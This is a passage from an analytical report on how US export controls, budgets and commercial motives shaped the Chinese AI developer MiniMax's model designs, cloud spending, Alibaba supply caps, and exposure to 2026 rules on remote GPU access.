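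Broader evidence supports this. In June 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) gave the research group Epoch AI's "best guess" that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. Exceptions are becoming more common. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists several, including a 285-billion-parameter model that China Telecom trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips and a model that the delivery company Meituan trained on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. MiniMax isn't among the article's examples of companies that have trained models on Chinese chips.

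### How much the controls explain

MiniMax attributes M4's design to a shortage of computing power, citing "persistent compute constraints" in its announcement. Chi and Xu reported that Yan Junjie, the founder, gave the model 50 out of 100 at a company event on 6 December and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

A shortage of computing power can have causes other than export controls. China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases may have contributed, and MiniMax's budget also limits how much computing power it can buy. If MiniMax had spent its entire research budget for the first half of 2026 on renting GPUs at the same rate as for M1, it could have kept about 33,000 running continuously, whereas the largest American developers have hundreds of thousands. MiniMax would therefore have good reason to economise even if it could buy any chip.

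A design is stronger evidence of the controls' influence if it makes up for something they specifically took away. Lightning attention provides little such evidence, because it mainly saves arithmetic and memory, while the H800's weakness is its slow links to other chips. The technique helps any company that is short of chips, whatever the reason. Text-01's size limit doesn't show the controls' influence either, since a standard server with eight H100s has the same 640 gigabytes of memory as the machine MiniMax designed for.

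The return to full attention is further evidence that export controls alone don't explain MiniMax's efficient designs. Washington had not given MiniMax free access to better chips between M1 and M2, yet the company dropped its most distinctive efficiency measure because the quality wasn't good enough. Sun doesn't mention export controls when explaining the change. Sun does write that "Compute is finite" and that the search for efficient attention is a race to save it, but that is true of every lab. M2 still saved computation by using a small number of active parameters, so MiniMax may have kept the same aim but changed its method.

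Developers with far more chips use similar techniques. Sun recommended studying OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, both of which use sliding-window attention to save computation. The sparse attention in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is weaker evidence that developers would use such designs without export controls, because DeepSeek is subject to the same controls. CISPO has even less to do with the controls, since any company would like to train a model in half the steps.

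MiniMax also has a commercial motive to make its models cheap to run, which would be reason enough even without export controls. In the prospectus for its share sale, it linked the efficiency of its models to its profitability, and inference made up more than 90% of its cost of sales. Halving the cost of inference would therefore cut the cost of sales by more than 45%.

The evidence that export controls shaped MiniMax's designs is strongest for its H20 software and M4. The H20, which MiniMax tuned its software for, would not exist without the US rules. The United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and M4 reduces the need for this memory. The technique isn't unique to companies under restrictions, though. *HiSparse* (2026) describes a system that keeps the full KV cache outside a GPU's fast memory and brings in only what sparse attention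 needs. MiniMax might have adopted something similar anyway, but the controls probably made it more urgent and helped justify the effort spent on Huawei's chips.

Apart from its architecture, MiniMax may also have saved money through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, alleged that MiniMax had trained its models on Claude's outputs. Distillation can give a developer good training examples without the cost of producing them itself. The allegation is unproven and comes from a competitor. If it is true, MiniMax could have reached a given level of quality with less data preparation and fewer experiments. The estimates of GPU time for M1 would not change, because processing a token takes the same computation regardless of its source.

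## Rented computing power, overseas data centres and the rules on remote access

MiniMax rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, which its IPO prospectus called a "light-asset" strategy. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* concluded from the prospectus that the company owned no training clusters. US export controls therefore affect MiniMax mainly through its suppliers, and the amount it pays them is the best public indicator of how much computing power it has.

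### What MiniMax spends

MiniMax's spending on cloud services for training in 2024 was 460.8% of revenue, according to the *Financial Information* chapter of its prospectus. Revenue was $30.5 million, so it spent about $141 million. It spent almost the same amount, $142 million (266.5% of revenue), in the first nine months of 2025.

MiniMax presented the falling percentage as a sign of better training efficiency, but the bill rose 38% in a year, from about $103 million in the first nine months of 2024. The percentage fell only because revenue nearly tripled.

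Cloud services for training made up 74% of MiniMax's research spending in 2024 and 79% in the first nine months of 2025. If the share stayed at 79%, these services cost an estimated $200 million or so in the whole of 2025 and about $235 million in the first half of 2026. The 2026 estimate is consistent with the company's reported pay bill of $68.9 million for that half-year. Even if every employee had worked in research, at least $228 million of the research budget would have been spent on things other than pay.

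| Period | Cloud services for training | Cost of sales (mostly inference) | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over $45 million | $4 million | $3.1 million |
| 2024 | $141 million | $27 million | $10.0 million |
| January–September 2025 | $142 million | $41 million | $58.3 million |
| 2025 | about $200 million (estimate) | $59 million | $75.9 million |
| January–June 2026 | about $235 million (estimate) | $96 million | $75.6 million |

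At the M1 rental rate of $2.07 an hour, the 2024 bill would have paid for about 7,700 H800s running all year, and the bill for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 26,000 running for those six months. Both numbers are probably too high, because cloud bills also cover storage, networking and ordinary processors. Still, the cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 H800s that MiniMax described for Text-01 was probably just part of what it was renting at the time. The rest would have gone to video and speech models, experiments and other work.

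Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power because prices change. If a chip shortage raises rental prices, MiniMax can pay more for less computing power. The growth in its spending therefore doesn't show that export controls had little effect.

MiniMax has more use for inference chips like the H20 now that its balance of spending has shifted from training towards inference. Training cost more than five times MiniMax's total cost of sales in 2024, but only about two and a half times in the first half of 2026.

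### Who the suppliers are

The prospectus identifies MiniMax's main suppliers only by letter. From its descriptions, ChinaTalk classes cloud suppliers A, B, C, G and H as Chinese, I and K as based in Singapore, and J as incorporated in both China and Singapore.

A supplier's home country doesn't reveal where its computers are. Alibaba Cloud, for example, is a Chinese company with data centres in several countries, and a Singapore company can rent out machines in Malaysia or Japan. The list also doesn't show which suppliers MiniMax used for training and which for inference.

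MiniMax has an ordinary reason to rent computers abroad, because 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside mainland China. People in the United States or the Philippines who chat with Talkie characters get faster replies from a nearby data centre, and keeping foreign users' data out of China can make it easier to comply with privacy laws. One would expect a company with these customers to have suppliers in Singapore even if it did all its training in China, so those suppliers are weak evidence that MiniMax trained models on chips it couldn't have obtained at home.

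### Alibaba as supplier and shareholder

MiniMax's dealings with Alibaba are much better documented than those with its other suppliers, because Alibaba is also a large shareholder. Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax in December 2025 and 11.36% in August 2026, after MiniMax issued new shares. Hong Kong's listing rules treat a shareholder of this size as a "connected person". A listed company has to disclose its regular business with connected persons, set an annual cap on it and, for large amounts, get the other shareholders' approval.

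MiniMax started using Alibaba Cloud in 2022, when it spent about $40,000. Purchases reached $10 million in 2024 and then grew more than sevenfold in a year. MiniMax said it had compared several providers and given Alibaba a larger share because of its prices, technical compatibility and reliability. Before listing, it capped these purchases at $115 million for 2026, $125 million for 2027 and $135 million for 2028.

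Those caps lasted less than eight months. TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026) reported a 220% increase in the ceiling on a three-year agreement. The filing behind the report, MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), is dated 26 August and raises the caps to $300 million for 2026, $400 million for 2027 and $500 million for 2028. The $1.2 billion is the sum of the three, so it includes the $75.6 million MiniMax had already spent by the end of June.

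MiniMax also describes the caps as estimates, and it can spend less. But the filing explains how it arrived at the 2026 cap, which gives some indication of its plans. In July MiniMax raised about $2 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, and it set aside $1.62 billion of this for AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, or an extra $92.6 million a month. In 2025 Alibaba's bills had equalled 30% of MiniMax's research spending. Applying the same share to the extra money for the rest of 2026 gives about $153 million, and doubling the first half's purchases gives another $151 million. Together these come to $304 million, almost exactly the new cap.

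The 30% figure is rough because some of what MiniMax buys from Alibaba is for inference, which MiniMax doesn't count as research. Alibaba's share of MiniMax's estimated total cloud costs was about 6% in 2024, a third in the first nine months of 2025 and just under a quarter in the first half of 2026. Most of MiniMax's computing power therefore came from companies whose contracts are not public.

The new caps needed the approval of shareholders other than Alibaba, at a meeting called for 15 September. Approval was close to a formality because Yan Junjie controlled roughly 70% of the eligible votes. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, and he was free to vote on the caps, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

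Alibaba also paid MiniMax about $500,000 to use its models in the first half of 2026, less than 1% of what MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud. The revised caps would allow these payments to reach up to $33 million in 2028.

Alibaba's conflicting interests matter more when chips are scarce. It develops the Qwen models, which compete with MiniMax's, and has to divide its data-centre capacity between its own researchers and outside customers. Its 11.36% stake in MiniMax gives it a reason to keep the company supplied with computing power, but that stake is worth much less to it than the success of its own models.

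### Signs that MiniMax is buying hardware

MiniMax may no longer be renting all of its computing power. The value of its property, plant and equipment rose from $1.6 million at the end of 2025 to $74.9 million six months later. MiniMax did not explain the increase, but servers are the most likely reason, because $73 million is far more than a company with 568 employees would spend on office equipment.

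Much of the equipment probably arrived late in the half-year or was not yet in use. Equipment worth $75 million with a five-year working life would depreciate by $7.5 million every six months, but MiniMax recorded depreciation of only $2.3 million.

If all of the money went on AI servers, it would have bought fewer than 2,000 GPUs, at around $40,000 each including a share of the server and network costs. That is about the size of the Text-01 cluster, but less than a tenth of what MiniMax could have rented with its training budget for the same period.

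Long-term prepayments and similar assets also rose, from $0.9 million to $100.8 million. They could be deposits on more equipment or advance payments for several years of cloud capacity. MiniMax reported no significant capital commitments at the end of June and no detailed plans for large capital purchases, so it had probably not yet signed contracts for a big data centre of its own. It could have done so since then with the money it raised in July.

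The export rules would apply more directly to MiniMax if it owned its hardware. It could buy Chinese chips freely, but because it is headquartered in Shanghai, it would need a US licence to build a Blackwell cluster, even abroad.

### How the controls reach a company that rents

A company that rents its computers doesn't apply for export licences, and it may not know how its suppliers obtained their chips. The controls affect it through higher prices, waiting lists and older hardware. Its suppliers can also lose all access to new chips, as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary did when the US blacklisted it in November 2026. MiniMax's main agreement is with a different company, Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. in China, and blacklisting one subsidiary doesn't automatically cover the rest of a group. The listing could still reduce the capacity Alibaba can offer abroad.

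MiniMax's reliance on US technology was material in any ordinary sense. It was spending almost 80% of its research budget on rented computers, and the only training chips it had named were Nvidia's. Its warning to investors that export controls could leave its Chinese vendors short of hardware therefore describes its business better than its claim that it used no material US technology directly.

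MiniMax's finances help to distinguish the effect of the controls from a lack of money. At the end of June 2026 it had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets, more than four times its research spending for the previous six months. By 21 August it still had about $1.5 billion left of the July money meant for infrastructure and research. Yet it named computing power as the main constraint on M4, which it released in December. MiniMax could have paid for more chips, at least for a while, so limited supply was probably part of the reason for the shortage.

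This evidence has limits, because MiniMax was losing money quickly and had to make its cash last, and new capacity can take months to arrange even without export controls. By August, MiniMax had used up the $338 million from its January listing that it had set aside for AI infrastructure, although it had originally planned to spend the proceeds over a period running to 2030. In the five weeks after the July fundraising, it spent another $93 million on infrastructure and research. Money was a tighter constraint on M1 and M2, which MiniMax developed before it could raise money on the stock market.

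### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it couldn't lawfully import. When a developer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, only data crosses the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised as early as 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export.

However, BIS warned in May 2025 that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer would use their chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This would not normally apply to ordinary commercial models such as MiniMax's.

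The owner of the data centre also mattered. The licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so Alibaba couldn't avoid it by having new H100s delivered to its own site in Singapore. A Singapore company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to Alibaba or MiniMax. Whether MiniMax's Singapore suppliers needed a licence for such chips therefore depends on who owns them, since a company based in Singapore may belong to a Chinese group.

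American lawmakers regarded remote access as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate it. BIS's rule on remote access to GPUs then took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it is already binding, but the agency can still revise it after considering public comments.

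The new rule hardly affects the models MiniMax has released so far. A rental that was lawful in 2025 doesn't become unlawful because the rules changed in 2026. Even M4 came out only weeks after the rule took effect, so MiniMax must have done nearly all of M4's training before then.

Other companies have drawn more suspicion over their use of overseas computing. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The blacklisting of Megaspeed reflects similar suspicions. Such routes may have been available to Chinese developers, but these cases are not evidence that MiniMax used them. Two of MiniMax's suppliers are based in Singapore, as Megaspeed is, but so are many other cloud companies.

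In October 2026, MiniMax was reportedly cleared under China's own export controls to offer its models abroad. That clearance does not give it the right to use American chips.

The rule on remote access could have a greater effect on MiniMax's plans. The company intends to spend most of the $1.62 billion by the end of 2027, and renting Blackwell chips abroad would have been an obvious way to use some of it. The more the rule restricts such rentals, the more MiniMax will have to rely on older Nvidia chips in China, any H200s its suppliers can get, and Chinese chips. If it can't rent enough suitable chips near its customers abroad, it may have to serve them from China or let foreign cloud companies run its models.
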